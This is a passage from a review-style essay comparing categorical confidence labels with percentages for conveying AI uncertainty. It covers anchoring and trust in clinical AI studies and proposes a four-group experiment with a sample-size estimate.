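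Percentages can also mislead people in ways that categories partly avoid. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, warns that numbers from a machine can imply more precision than the system has, and that people with weak number skills may misread them. An AI system may have no basis for distinguishing 73% from 68%, and a range of 55–80% reflects that imprecision better. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study that offers some experimental support for ordered levels. In it, displays that ranked uncertainty instead of giving exact values helped people adjust how they used a model.

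None of these experiments shows that people decide faster with categories than with percentages, and faster decisions may not be better ones. People in Kim's experiment who saw a general hedge spent 2.23 minutes on a question, compared with 1.84 without one. Some of the extra time probably went into the checking that hedges are supposed to encourage. Speed would help a doctor with a long list of clear cases more than it would help someone deciding whether to take a drug.

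The best argument for categories is that they can include a next step. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of long AI answers, points out that people may notice an uncertain passage and still not know whether it matters or what to do about it. Unlike "62%", a category that includes the instruction "Check the dose with a pharmacist" solves that problem. Adam's results suggest that people would often follow such advice.

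### Authority, anchoring and hidden doubt

People may trust an official-looking category more than the evidence behind it justifies. The interviewee who thought "high confidence" meant "already checked" is one example. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* sometimes kept their BI-RADS category after seeing the AI output but changed how confident they were in it. They did so mainly because they trusted the AI system more than their first judgement, not because they had seen something new in the image. Neither result shows that people would have trusted a percentage less.

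The same is true of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first judgement one sees. The radiologists in Dratsch's study followed wrong categories, and the junior residents in Dusunceli Atman's followed wrong percentages that came with an interpretation. Even advice with no stated confidence can have this effect. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence didn't vary with whether the system was right. Anchoring is a reason to be careful with any AI suggestion, but so far it isn't evidence against categories in particular.

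A more specific objection to categories is that a single label can hide differences in risk that would change the best decision. None of the display experiments covered here tested whether people would act on those differences if they could see them. Percentages also don't reveal an error when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray interpretation, the AI system gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence, which almost any set of categories would also have placed at the top of the scale.

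### The missing comparison

Dratsch and colleagues used categories with published ranges and linked actions, but did not show participants percentages. Warren and colleagues compared labels with percentages, but their labels had no published ranges or linked actions, and participants made no decisions. The missing experiment would have people make decisions from the same AI output, with some seeing percentages and others seeing complete BI-RADS-style categories.

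Such an experiment should also separate the category from the action, since Adam's results suggest that an instruction has a large effect by itself. Four groups would be enough:

| | No action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "70%" | "70%: check before use" |
| Category | "Likely (55–80%)" | "Likely (55–80%): check before use" |

Comparing the rows would show what people lose or gain when a category replaces the number, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the instruction. The test should include answers with confidence near both ends of a category's range, such as 56% and 79%, because people who see only the category can't tell them apart. Researchers should count how often participants follow wrong answers and reject right ones, and record trust separately.

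Detecting a difference of five percentage points in accuracy between formats would take much larger groups than most of these experiments had. If accuracy were 65% with one format and 70% with another, and each person answered eight questions, researchers would need about 410 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This calculation uses Villavicencio's assumption about how similar one person's answers are to each other.

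Studies should also give the AI system a realistic error rate. The AI system was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's later cases and half of Kim's questions, and people who see errors that often may be more suspicious than users of a system that rarely fails.

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) describes an experiment in which people saw numeric confidence and learned after each question whether the model had been right. This feedback let them judge the model's reliability without using the confidence scores. Outside the laboratory, people often never find out whether the model was right, so the main test should withhold the answers until the end. A longer study could then give people feedback over several weeks to see whether they learn what each category means, as radiologists do through training and audits.
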